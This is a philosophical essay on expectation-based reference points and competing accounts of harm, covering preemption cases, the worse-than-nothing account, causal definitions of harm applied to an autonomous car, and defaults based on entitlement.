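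If a person wasn't sure what to expect, the model compares the outcome with everything she thought possible and averages the results. If the worker with a 90 per cent chance of a bonus receives it, her total is 11,000, made up of 10,000 in money and 10 per cent of the 10,000-dollar gain over getting nothing. If she doesn't receive it, her total is −18,000, because she gets no money and feels 90 per cent of the 10,000-dollar loss, which counts double. The average is 8,100, which is 900 less than the average amount of money, because her gains don't cancel out losses that count double. In the published version of the paper, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) note that people simply maximise consumption utility when nothing is uncertain.

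A person's expectations also depend on what she plans to do. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 100 dollars to a shopper and costs 120, and that losses count double. If she expects to buy the shoes, buying them scores −20. Going home without them scores −80, which is −200 for the lost shoes plus 120 for the money she kept, so she buys. If she doesn't expect to buy, paying feels like a loss, and she keeps her money. Kőszegi and Rabin use the term "personal equilibrium" for a plan that a person would want to carry out if she expected to. For this shopper, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria at any price between about 67 and 150 dollars.

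Kőszegi and Rabin give two examples to support measuring gains and losses against what people expected instead of what they already have. In the first, someone who expects a painful dental procedure finds out that she doesn't need it. This may feel like a gain, even though she has nothing more than someone who never expected the procedure. The second is a lottery experiment by Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov. Whether people won or lost 8 dollars, they were happier if the other possible outcome had been losing 32 dollars than if it had been winning 32.

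The direct evidence is weaker. In an unpublished experiment, Ariely and Kőszegi told half of an MIT class that they had a 90 per cent chance of receiving a mug and told the other half 10 per cent. They then asked the students how much they would sell the mug for if they got it. The prices differed in the predicted direction, but not significantly, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that the result is inconsistent with their model. They also accept that expectations aren't the only reference point, since stepping out of a warm apartment into a Boston winter feels cold however much you expect it. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) derives the reference point from people's preferences instead of their expectations.

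### Agents that pursue their own prediction errors

Gershman considers what would happen if an agent chose its goals by how much better than expected it would do. Its objective would be the discounted sum of its future prediction errors. Writing out the first few errors shows what this amounts to:

R₁ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀) + γ[R₂ + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + …

Each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the rewards and the very first estimate remain. On average, the rewards add up to V(s₀), and the expected sum of errors is

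U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

This assumes that the agent's estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while it adds up the errors. If its estimate is exactly right, U is zero, and the agent has no reason to pursue something it already knows to be good. Gershman considers this useful for an agent that should keep learning. An agent that only maximised value might solve a maze and then stay at the end, collecting the same reward for ever, while an agent that maximised U would move on to a new goal.

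However, such an agent may prefer a worse goal just because it underestimates that goal's value. Suppose the agent correctly estimates that one goal is worth 50, but estimates that another is worth 5 when it is worth 20. The expected errors are 0 and 15, so the agent picks the worse goal. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. With these numbers, the agent switches to the better goal once α is above one third.

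Some evidence suggests that people care about prediction errors for their own sake. Gershman cites a gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were from moment to moment. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when this means a lower total. But happiness during a gambling task is a narrow test, and Gershman leaves to future experiments the question of whether the theory can predict which goals people choose.

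### An execution, a rumour and a theft

A court sentences a man to death and schedules the execution for a year later. He has no appeals left and never doubts that it will happen. By the last morning he has long expected to die, so the prediction error is zero. The measure therefore assigns no impact to the execution and all of it to the day of the sentence, when his prospects collapsed. Yet he might have lived for decades if a guard had let him escape that last morning.

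We could try to fix this by comparing the execution with what the man expected before his trial. That works for him, but not for the people who grew up expecting the supernova. If the sun explodes when they expect it to, they all die, but their expectations never fell. We could also ask what they were entitled to expect, but that makes the measure partly moral.

Now suppose the worker's firm has secretly decided not to pay the bonus, and the news leaks out through nine rumours. Each rumour lowers her probability of getting the bonus by 10 percentage points and her expectation by 1,000 dollars. The changes add up to −9,000 dollars, the same as if she had heard the news all at once. The firm's eventual announcement doesn't change her expectation, so all the impact comes from the rumours, even though they didn't cost her any money.

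The leak may hurt more if it comes out slowly. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin present a later model in which people experience gains and losses whenever their beliefs about present or future consumption change. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) adds that when bad news arrives all at once, each further bit hurts less than the one before. For example, if a loss of x thousand dollars hurts by 2√x, hearing about the whole $9,000 loss at once hurts by 6, while hearing about it through nine separate rumours of $1,000 each hurts by 18. However, she can't have known in advance that every rumour would be bad, or she would have given up on the bonus at the first one.

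Finally, suppose a trustee steals 50,000 dollars from a woman's 200,000-dollar account, and she never finds out about the theft. Her estimate stays at 200,000, so the theft has no impact on her when it happens. In Gershman's formula, V − V̂ is now −50,000. She will be disappointed by that amount if she spends the money, though she may think the stock market caused the loss. But if she was saving the money for her niece and dies without spending it, she will never have a prediction error.

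Ancient philosophers had a similar dispute about grief. The classicist Isabelle Chouinard discusses the Cyrenaics, a school that made pleasure the goal of life. According to Cicero, they held that only unexpected evils cause grief, and they recommended imagining future misfortunes. Plutarch reports in *De Tranquillitate Animi* that Carneades also thought that, in important matters, grief comes entirely from the unexpected.

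Epicurus disagreed, arguing in a passage from Cicero (quoted on the site WIST) that foresight doesn't make evils any lighter. He thought every misfortune is bad enough when it comes, and that people who keep thinking about it beforehand only make their misery permanent, and suffer for nothing if it never happens.

Modern scholars disagree about what the Cyrenaic exercise was supposed to achieve. According to Chouinard, Margaret Graver interprets it as bringing some of the pain of a misfortune forward without changing the total, much as the rumours spread out the bad news about the bonus. Chouinard objects that the exercise would then be pointless for people who wanted more pleasure and less pain. On her reading, imagining a misfortune doesn't hurt, and low expectations lead to less grief and more joy.

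### Is it the news that matters, or the event?

Cicero himself argues in *Tusculan Disputations* 3.23 that an unexpected misfortune may feel heavier but isn't actually greater. He thinks it seems greater because it is recent. In *Tusculan Disputations* 3.22, he adds that grief fades gradually even though its cause hasn't changed. But he also thinks time teaches people that some of the things they grieved over were never very important.

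We can put the distinction between news and event in terms of value:

Impact of the news = V̂ after hearing it − V̂ before

Impact of the event = V with the event − V without it

| What happens | Impact of the news | Impact of the event |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays a bonus it has already confirmed | 0 | +10,000 dollars |
| The state executes the man on the expected day | 0 | The loss of the life he would otherwise have had |
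| The trustee steals money and the owner never finds out | 0 | −50,000 dollars |

This explains how an expected event can be both no news and a disaster. The event's impact still depends on goals, since V depends on what the affected party wants. But accepting this explanation means granting that changes in expectation can't measure how much an event matters, because they are zero in all three cases.

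Someone who thinks that only the event matters also has to concede that hearing bad news can make a person better or worse off, even if it does nothing to prevent the event. The condemned man may spend a year in fear, and the driver who heard about the lane closure at breakfast could phone ahead.

Turner's definition is easier to defend as an account of when something feels like news, but even as an account of feelings it is probably incomplete. A man who has expected his execution for a year may still be terrified on the morning it happens. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can allow for this because it counts the outcome itself as well as how far it departs from expectations. But to say how much the execution harms him, we still need to know how his life would have gone without it.

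## Is harm being worse off than you would have been?

On the temporal account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. This gives the wrong result for Immerman's patient, whose health keeps declining after a treatment that slows his disease. Suppose his health scores 60 before the treatment and 50 a month later, and would have fallen to 30 without it. Compared with the past, the treatment seems to have lowered his score by 10 points, although it left him 20 points better off than he would have been.

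Immerman notes that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't, and concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant. The disease being treated is external because the treatment didn't cause it and the patient would have had it anyway. A second illness caused by the treatment wouldn't be external, so the right comparison would be with a patient who had neither the treatment nor that illness.

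We could also keep the past as the baseline but count only the changes that the event caused. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the view that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than before. The treatment then does no harm, because the disease caused the decline. Immerman's counterexample to such accounts is a case where someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and she falls and skins her knee. The push makes her worse off than she was a moment earlier, but it saves her life. But Zhou is defining harm in some respect, and the push did harm her knee. Immerman is asking about harm overall, and to judge that we need to know that the car would have hit her.

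In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defends the past baseline by distinguishing suffering harm from being harmed by someone. The declining patient suffers a harm, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed him. Unruh also counts ill-being as a harm in itself, alongside losses of well-being. This would cover a baby born in pain, who has no better past to compare with.

### The counterfactual comparative account

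The more popular view is the counterfactual comparative account, on which the overall harm that an event does to a person is

Harm = W(without the event) − W(with the event)

where W is how well the person's life goes as a whole. A negative result is a benefit. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, specifies "without the event" as the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, much like Lewis's reading of counterfactuals. The account assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened.

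The counterfactual account gives plausible answers in many cases. The treatment benefits the patient and the push benefits the pedestrian. A vaccination hurts, but it benefits a child overall if she would otherwise have fallen ill. The account also explains how death can harm someone. An executed man has no level of well-being to compare with the one he had before, but we can still ask how good the rest of his life would have been. If it would have contained only agony, his death didn't harm him overall. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (Adam Wingårdh, LSE, 2026) still describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones in its abstract.

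### Two cases of preemption

The best-known objection comes from cases of preemption, in which one cause brings about a bad outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced. Philosophers also use the word when the second cause would have produced an even worse outcome.

In Alastair Norcross's fictional example, a philosopher called Phil annoys Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach famous for his temper, and Knight chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Suppose Phil's life is worth 90 if Knight leaves him alone, 50 if Knight chokes him and 10 if Knight dismembers him. If Knight hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him, so the harm of the choking is 10 − 50 = −40. The account therefore implies that Knight benefited Phil by choking him.

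Eggleston (2025) observes in *Some Acts Really Harm* that the more malevolent a person is, the more often this calculation will count their attacks as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. It can also count a kind person's help as harm. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman describes cheering up a sad friend with a few kind words. If he hadn't spoken, he would have invited her out to eat, which would have cheered her up even more. This calculation therefore implies that his kind words harmed her.

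In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so without the heart attack he would have lived only a millisecond longer. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did him essentially no harm.

Neil Feit answers that the heart attack and the cannonball harm Batman together, because he would have been better off if neither had occurred. But this doesn't make the heart attack harmful on its own. It is also harder to apply to Knight, because the dismemberment never happens and so can't be one of two events that together harm Phil.

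### How can a heart attack cause a death that would have happened anyway?

Lewis used preemption to argue that one event can cause another even if the second would have happened without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the counterfactual account of harm fails in Batman's case for the same reason that a simple counterfactual theory of causation does. They borrow a solution from Halpern's work on actual causation, the study of which particular events caused which others.

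Their model has five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. H stands for the heart attack and C for the cannonball hitting Batman's body. The others depend on these two:

- S = H: Batman's heart stops if he has a heart attack.
- K = C and not S: the cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating.
- D = S or K: he dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him.

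| Situation | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary test of whether the heart attack is a cause is to remove it and let everything else follow from the equations. H becomes 0, so S becomes 0. The cannonball now hits a living man, so K becomes 1. Batman still dies, so by this test the heart attack made no difference.

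Halpern's definition lets us hold some variables at the values they actually had while we change the suspected cause. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so we may hold K at 0. If we then remove the heart attack, S becomes 0, K stays at 0, and Batman lives. The heart attack therefore counts as a cause of his death.

If Batman hadn't had a heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the last row of the table isn't a prediction. Holding K at 0 rules out death by cannonball, so that we can see whether the heart attack made a difference by the other route. We can't hold K at 1, because that isn't what happened. The same method can't show that the cannonball caused his death. If we remove it, Batman's heart has still stopped, and he dies whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

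The definition also requires that the cause and the effect both occurred and that no part of the cause is superfluous. The result depends on which variables the model includes. If it included only H, C and D, we would have no K to hold fixed, and the heart attack and the cannonball would play the same role. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that doing so requires stating the causal structure.

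They count an event as harmful only if it caused a worse outcome rather than a better one, and that outcome falls below a default level of well-being. They apply this definition to an autonomous car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, but whose driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to respond to a warning. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

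The collision with the stationary car didn't happen, so we can hold it at "no", as we did with K. Bob would then have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve caused his injury, and it harmed him if being unhurt is the default. But if we don't hold the collision fixed, he would have suffered a worse injury without the swerve. Beckers and colleagues therefore say that the swerve harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right about his driving, adding this option to the model makes the swerve a strict harm.

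The case of the pedestrian's skinned knee has the same structure, with the push in place of the swerve. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the push would probably be a harm but not a strict harm, if being unhurt is again the default. Immerman calls it a benefit, though he and Beckers and colleagues could agree about everything that happened.

### Worse than nothing

Immerman imagines Knight telling Phil that the choking didn't harm him because the alternative was dismemberment. Phil could reply that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him alone. This suggests what Immerman calls the worse-than-nothing account, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. On this account, the harm of the choking is 90 − 50 = 40. The kind words count as a benefit, because the friend would have stayed sad if Immerman had done nothing.

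Immerman concludes that a baseline should generally be neutral. A very bad act can look good compared with a terrible alternative, and a kindness looks like a harm compared with a more generous one. He prefers descriptive neutrality to moral neutrality because people sometimes have a duty to harm. Suppose a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The rock harms the dog compared with doing nothing to it, but a baseline of doing one's duty implies that it doesn't, because the parent has a duty to throw it.

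One consequence is that neglect usually isn't harm. A man who lets his niece drown while he is supposed to be watching her leaves her no worse off than if he had done nothing. Immerman replies that failing to help can be very wrong without being a harm, and that drowning her himself would have been worse.

The word "nothing" also needs defining, since even breathing uses up a little of the oxygen in a room. Immerman suggests that doing nothing to someone could mean doing virtually nothing, or neither harming nor benefiting them. The second reading would make the definition circular, since it uses harm to define harm. He leaves the choice open but says that the comparison should cover only the time while the act takes place. Suppose you poison someone's drink, then change your mind and knock the glass out of her hand, bruising her. Knocking it away benefits her, because she was about to drink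 the poison. But over the whole episode, you have left her with a bruise she wouldn't otherwise have had.

The account helps Phil but not Batman. If the heart attack had done nothing to Batman, the cannonball would still have killed him.

### A kick and a song

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that people can do several things at once. In one of their examples, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. In the other, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her an even nicer song. If either singer had left out the song, the kick would still have happened, and if either had left out the kick, the song would still have happened. With invented numbers for pleasure and pain:

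| | Alexander and Brian | Alexandra and Brianna |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | −10 | −5 |
| Song | +5 | +10 |
| Both, as happened | −5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Brian ends up at −5, and he would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the worse-than-nothing account implies that the song harmed him. Brianna ends up at +5 instead of 0, so the account implies that the kick didn't harm her. The ordinary counterfactual account gets both cases right, because Brian would have been at −10 without the song and Brianna would have been at +10 without the kick.

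Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs:

- We could treat singing while kicking as a single act. But then we couldn't say that Alexander did one thing that harmed Brian and another that didn't.
- We could judge only the total effect that one person has on another. Alexandra's total effect on Brianna is good, but she still did something that harmed her.
- We could ask what would have happened if Alexander hadn't sung and hadn't done anything instead of singing. But he might only be interested in showing off that he can do two things at once, in which case he wouldn't have kicked Brian either.
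- We could compare doing only the act in question with doing nothing. But suppose someone injects two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. This test implies that each injection did harm, even though the person who received both felt only pleasure.

Their objection is strong partly because it follows from Immerman's own advice to hold external factors constant. The song didn't cause the kick, and Alexander would have kicked Brian without the song. The kick is therefore external to the song by the same test that made the disease external to the treatment. But a baseline in which Alexander does nothing also removes the kick, so it doesn't hold that external factor constant.

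Johansson and Risberg now admit that their earlier counterexamples, published in 2023, were less decisive. In one, Bobby Knight chokes Phil when Phil asks the way to the library. If Knight had ignored him, Phil would have walked into the wrong building and met Knight's equally violent brother, who would have choked him. The worse-than-nothing account implies that Knight did no harm. Johansson and Risberg still find this wrong, but they can see why someone might accept it, since Phil was already on his way to the brother.

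### Are acts only better or worse than other acts?

Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from cases like Knight's. As Eggleston reports his view, the only basic facts are that an act leaves a person worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. Choking Phil was worse for him than leaving him alone and better for him than dismembering him, and on this view there is no further basic moral fact that it harmed him.

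Norcross thinks the meaning of "harm" depends on the conversation, though he doesn't want people to stop using the word. Suppose his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited everything, but he deserves nothing because he is an ungrateful son. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing his ingratitude can truly say that it benefited him.

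Norcross argues for this by rejecting three readings of "if the agent hadn't performed the act". The Knight case counts against reading it as the closest possible world in which the agent doesn't perform the act. The other two readings are that the agent was inactive and that the agent was absent, and Norcross tests both with a machine that inflicts pain. A woman can press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a victim will suffer agony. Button 99 makes the pain slightly less severe, each lower number reduces it a little more, and button 0 prevents it entirely. She presses 99. The victim is slightly better off than if she had been inactive or absent, so both readings imply that she benefited him. Norcross finds this absurd, because she could have spared him all the pain.

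Eggleston agrees about Knight but accepts that pressing 99 is a benefit. Only a monster would choose 99 over 0, but an act can be a benefit without reflecting well on the person who does it. He reverses the example to test Norcross's reasoning. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that makes it slightly less intense, though she could have prevented it altogether. If pressing 99 harms the victim because he needn't have suffered at all, then Angela benefits Vincent because he needn't have had any pleasure, even though she reduced the pleasure he was about to have.

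Eggleston then adds eleven buttons to Norcross's machine. Button 100 has the same effect as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 make the pain worse. If pressing 99 is still a harm, we have to put it in the same category as pressing 110, although 99 reduces the pain and 110 increases it. If pressing 99 is now a benefit, adding buttons that nobody pressed has changed it from a harm to a benefit.

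He also objects that contextualism would let someone truly say on Monday that an act was a harming, and then say on Tuesday, "What I said yesterday was true, but the act wasn't a harming." People understand that "here" refers to different places when different speakers use it. If "harm" worked in a similar way, it would be surprising that they hadn't noticed.

Immerman raises a different problem for contextualists. The story about Knight mentions the dismemberment, so that alternative is part of the conversation, but readers still think that the choking harmed Phil. He also considers the view that harm is always relative to a stated alternative, regardless of the conversation. On that view, giving a needy person 100 dollars harms them relative to giving 200, and a gruesome murder benefits its victim relative to an even more gruesome one. Norcross could accept these statements as comparisons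 but deny that they determine whether we should praise the donor or excuse the murderer.

Eggleston's examples weaken the case for contextualism, but he acknowledges that the dispute rests mostly on conflicting intuitions. The readings he defends also have trouble with the case of the kick and the song. If Alexander had been inactive or absent, he wouldn't have kicked Brian, so both readings imply that his singing harmed Brian.

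### Which alternatives are relevant?

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme keeps plain statements of harm but denies that every alternative is relevant to them. In his main example, Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. Blue drug B would relieve some symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and blue drug C would leave her even worse off. She doesn't know what the drugs do, likes blue, and takes B. If she hadn't taken B, she would have taken C.

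On the counterfactual account, taking drug B benefited Arya because she would otherwise have taken C, which would have been worse for her. But taking a blue drug harmed her, because she would otherwise have taken the red one, which would have been better for her. She did both by swallowing the same pill. The claim that B benefited her also fits badly with the fact that, for her own sake, she had no good reason to choose it over a cure.

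Thieme's solution is to ask whether an act leaves the person with a life close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. It works as follows:

1. List the lives the person could have, depending on what the agent does.
2. Separate the lives that are more similar to the best one from those that are more similar to the worst.
3. Find the pair of alternative acts that divides the lives in the same way.
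4. An act is a harm if doing it guarantees a life in the worse group, and a benefit if it guarantees one in the better group. If it guarantees neither, it is neither.

For Arya, the relevant choice is between the red drug and a blue one. Taking B guarantees a life in the worse group, so it harms her. For Phil, the relevant choice would be between leaving him alone and attacking him, so the choking harms him. Thieme also applies the method to Al Capone, who shoots a rival while setting off a bomb that would have killed the rival anyway. The relevant choice is whether to attack the rival at all, so the shooting harms the rival.

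Thieme considers more than total well-being when he compares lives. He thinks a drug that lifts Arya from a life not worth living to one barely worth living could benefit her, even if another drug would have cured her. But an investment that reduces a wealthy woman to a life barely worth living harms her if she could have stayed rich. The cases differ partly because Arya's life improves and the investor's gets worse, so his account again relies in part on comparison with the past. Thieme accepts that "close enough to the best" is vague, and that someone with higher standards could reasonably say the drug harmed Arya.

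Eggleston's complaint about the extra buttons seems to apply here too. Suppose only total well-being matters and the available lives are worth 100, 40 and 10. The life worth 40 is closer to the worst than to the best, so choosing it is a harm. If we add a life worth −100 that nobody chooses, 40 is closer to the best, and the same choice becomes a benefit.

Alexandra's kick is also a problem for Thieme's view. In the table, Brianna is at 10 with only the song, 5 with both the song and the kick, 0 with neither and −5 with only the kick. The better group contains the two outcomes with the song, so the relevant choice is whether to sing. Kicking doesn't determine that choice, so the kick counts as neither a harm nor a benefit. Thieme could try to avoid this by giving more weight to the pain itself when he compares the outcomes.

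### Is the dispute about the baseline or about causation?

Nobody doubts that Knight caused Phil's injuries, but people disagree about whether to compare Phil's life with one in which he was dismembered or one in which he was left alone. The pushed pedestrian also raises a question about the baseline for comparison, since Zhou and Immerman can agree that the push caused her to skin her knee. The kick and the song raise the question of how much of the agent's other behaviour the baseline should keep.

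Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that the leading accounts of harm are wrong to hold fixed what the agent would freely choose to do instead. Without that assumption, Knight can no longer excuse himself by citing his own readiness to dismember Phil, because he could have walked away.

This doesn't help with Batman, because a heart attack doesn't choose between actions, so the cannonball isn't what it would have done instead. We already know that he would have been better off alive. The question is whether the heart attack caused his death, even though the cannonball would have killed him a millisecond later.

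Whether Capone's case is about the baseline or about causation depends on who sets off the bomb. If Capone does, we can compare the rival's death with what would have happened if Capone had done nothing to him, and the harm is obvious. If another gangster sets it off at the moment Capone shoots, the rival dies even if Capone stays at home. Changing the baseline for Capone's behaviour no longer helps, so we need a theory of causation. On Halpern's definition, the shot and the bomb together cause the death, and each is part of the cause.

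There may be harms that neither approach fully explains. If you betray a friend's trust, the betrayal can arguably make her worse off in itself, apart from anything it causes. Philosophers call this kind of dependence "grounding", in which one thing is the case in virtue of another without being caused by it. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that the familiar cases show something philosophers have overlooked, that grounding matters for harm. He claims that no version of the counterfactual account can adequately meet this challenge and defends a new account that gives grounding a role. If he is right, a complete theory of harm needs to explain what makes someone's life worse, as well as what caused it and what to compare it with.

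## Does harm depend on what people were entitled to expect?

Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman's change of mind harms Robin. Ben Bradley, who came up with the example, finds this implausible because failing to benefit Robin isn't the same as harming him. This is the omission problem. The account seems to imply too much harm here, whereas it implied too little in the preemption cases.

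The problem is smaller than it first looks because, as Hanna points out, the account doesn't turn every missed benefit into a harm. Suppose Batman wonders whether to give Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have forgotten the idea, and Robin still wouldn't own the car. The golf clubs are different because Batman already meant to hand them over.

Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin a little. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by keeping the clubs from him, just as a thief harms a dying patient by stealing her medicine before it reaches her. The Joker affects Robin only through Batman's change of mind, so if the Joker's interference is a harm, the change of mind must be one too. Readers who think losing some golf clubs is too trivial to be a harm can add a minimum size for harms to the account. That minimum wouldn't rule out a case where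 Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, but Hanna thinks there is a harm in such a case. He adds that even a large harm needn't give Batman a decisive reason to go through with the gift.

Justin Klocksiem, who defends the counterfactual account, has offered two other replies. The first concerns Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead but then keeps it. Klocksiem argues that Archie's change of mind suggests he was never very likely to hand the hat over, so Jughead might not have got it anyway. Hanna answers that this depends on why Archie kept the hat. If he kept it because a fashion critic mocked it and he began to worry that Jughead would dislike it, he might instead have ignored the critic and given Jughead the hat.

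Klocksiem later replied that whether a harm exists is separate from who did it. On this view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do harm to him, because Batman plays only a passive part and breaks no obligation. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, object that if Batman makes a decision that is a harm to Robin, then Batman harms Robin, just as anyone who performs a kick thereby kicks.

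Carlson and colleagues also describe a case in which Batman has two sets of clubs, one excellent and one merely very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the excellent one. On Klocksiem's view, Batman harms Robin because he actively makes him the owner of the lesser clubs. The view also implies that Batman would not have harmed Robin by keeping both sets, even though this would have left Robin much worse off. Carlson and colleagues call this absurd.

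### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues approach the problem by adding a threshold. They give each outcome a utility u between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best) for the affected party, and choose a default utility d on the same scale. Let x be the event and o its outcome. The event harms the affected party if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
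- H2: x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

It strictly harms them if a third condition holds for the same alternative:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because Halpern's test for causes lets us hold some facts fixed when we find o′, as when we ruled out death by cannonball, whereas we find o″ without holding anything fixed. The two outcomes are usually the same, so the definitions of harm and strict harm rarely give different results.

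The definition needs both H1 and H2. For some diseases, surgeons can offer only temporary relief. A patient whose operation succeeds is still below the default of being alive and healthy, but no alternative would have left him better off. H2 therefore fails, and the operation didn't harm him. The golf clubs example shows why H2 isn't enough without H1. Batman's decision caused Robin to end up without clubs rather than with them, which satisfies H2, so the decision counts as a harm unless the default chosen for H1 rules that out.

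H3 allows ties, so the heart attack strictly harms Batman even though the cannonball would otherwise have killed him, which is just as bad. Ties can also produce an odder result when a parent must choose which of two children will live and chooses the first. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and change the choice, both children live, so H2 holds. If we don't hold it fixed, the other choice would have been equally bad, so H3 holds too. The choice therefore strictly harms the parent, as the opposite choice would have.

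### Clubs, tips and a prepaid order

Suppose receiving a benefit has a utility of 1 and going without it has a utility of 0. In each row of the table, one person withholds a benefit that another would otherwise have received.

| Who goes without | Default utility | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, who had no reason to count on new clubs | 0 | No, because 0 is not below 0 |
| Robin, as caddy to a professional golfer who has bought him clubs every season | 1 | Yes |
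| A waiter in the United States, where customers almost always tip | 1 | Yes |
| A waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip | 0 | No |
| A customer whose prepaid clubs the shop clerk won't hand over | 1 | Yes |

The causal structure is the same in every row, and only the default differs. A default of 0 also resolves the case of the two sets of clubs. If Robin had no claim to any clubs, the very good set leaves him well above the default, so H1 fails and Batman has done no harm.

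Under this definition, Batman can harm Robin without violating any obligation to him. Suppose Batman keeps his golf clubs, as he has every right to do, and a thief called Eve then robs Robin, which she wouldn't have dared to do if Robin had been holding a club. Let Robin's utility be 0 if he is robbed, 0.5 if he has no clubs but isn't robbed, and 1 if he has clubs and isn't robbed. With a default of 0.5, both H1 and H2 hold, so Batman has harmed Robin.

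Critics see this as just another case of failing to benefit someone. Beckers and colleagues reply that causing Robin to lack golf clubs is very different from causing him to be robbed. They also stress that harm, as they define it, is morally neutral, so Batman may have harmed Robin without being to blame.

### Which options did the car have?

People can agree on the default and still disagree about harm. For example, Bob and the manufacturer of his autonomous car disagree about harm after the car steers him into a safety fence, even though both can accept a default of 1, the utility of being unhurt. His injury leaves him 0.5 below that default.

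The manufacturer allowed the car only two actions: carry on or steer into the fence. Bob adds a third, which is to alert him.

| Alternative to the fence | Outcome for Bob | H1 and H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and hit the stationary car | 0 | Hold | Fails, because 0.5 is more than 0 |
| Alert Bob, who steers around the obstacle | 1 | Hold | Holds |
| Alert Bob, who reacts too late | 0 | Hold | Fails |

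The manufacturer can justify the swerve by pointing out that carrying on would have strictly harmed Bob.

Whether Bob could have steered around the obstacle is a question of fact. Whether the alert counts as an option is harder to settle, because the manufacturer decided not to include one. A company shouldn't be able to reduce the harm its cars do by giving them fewer choices, any more than Knight can excuse choking Phil by saying he was ready to dismember him. One could avoid this problem by asking whether the car's design harmed Bob, instead of whether the swerve did, because a car that alerts its driver is clearly an alternative to one that doesn't.

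In an example from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica rescues Betty from a river by pulling her out by the arm, which breaks. Whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on both Veronica's options and the default. If Veronica's only other option was to let Betty drown, the rescue didn't harm Betty. If she could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, the rescue harmed Betty if the default is being safe and unhurt, but not if the default is drowning.

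Beckers and colleagues find the lower default defensible, since survival is presumably all that matters to someone in Betty's situation. But no outcome is below that default, so Veronica wouldn't have harmed Betty even by breaking her arm on purpose during the rescue. That is a strong reason to choose the higher default.

### Predicting a benefit and being entitled to it

Beckers and colleagues justify Robin's low default by saying that nothing in the story suggests he is entitled to expect golf clubs. Their other examples rely on different considerations. The caddy can predict new clubs from past seasons, and the American waiter depends on tips for much of his income. The customer who paid in advance is entitled to his clubs even if the shop has a terrible delivery record.

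*The Ethics of Expectations*, a 2023 chapter, illustrates two of the meanings of "expect" that these examples mix. In its examples, expecting rain tomorrow is a prediction, while expecting students to do the reading is a prescription. A teacher can hold the second kind of expectation and still be sure that half the class hasn't done the reading.

A prediction can help create an entitlement. A philosopher writing for the Law Futures Centre argues that reasonable expectations can create duties even without direct reciprocity or tacit consent. This could explain why the caddy has a claim to clubs nobody promised him. One condition is that the prediction must rest on evidence, which being given new clubs for several seasons would provide.

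Evidence can't be sufficient to set the default, though. Suppose a burglar has watched a house for weeks and reasonably predicts that the owner will leave the door unlocked tonight, but the owner locks it. If the default is what the burglar predicted, the owner has harmed him. A default based on what he was entitled to avoids this result, because he had no claim to anything inside.

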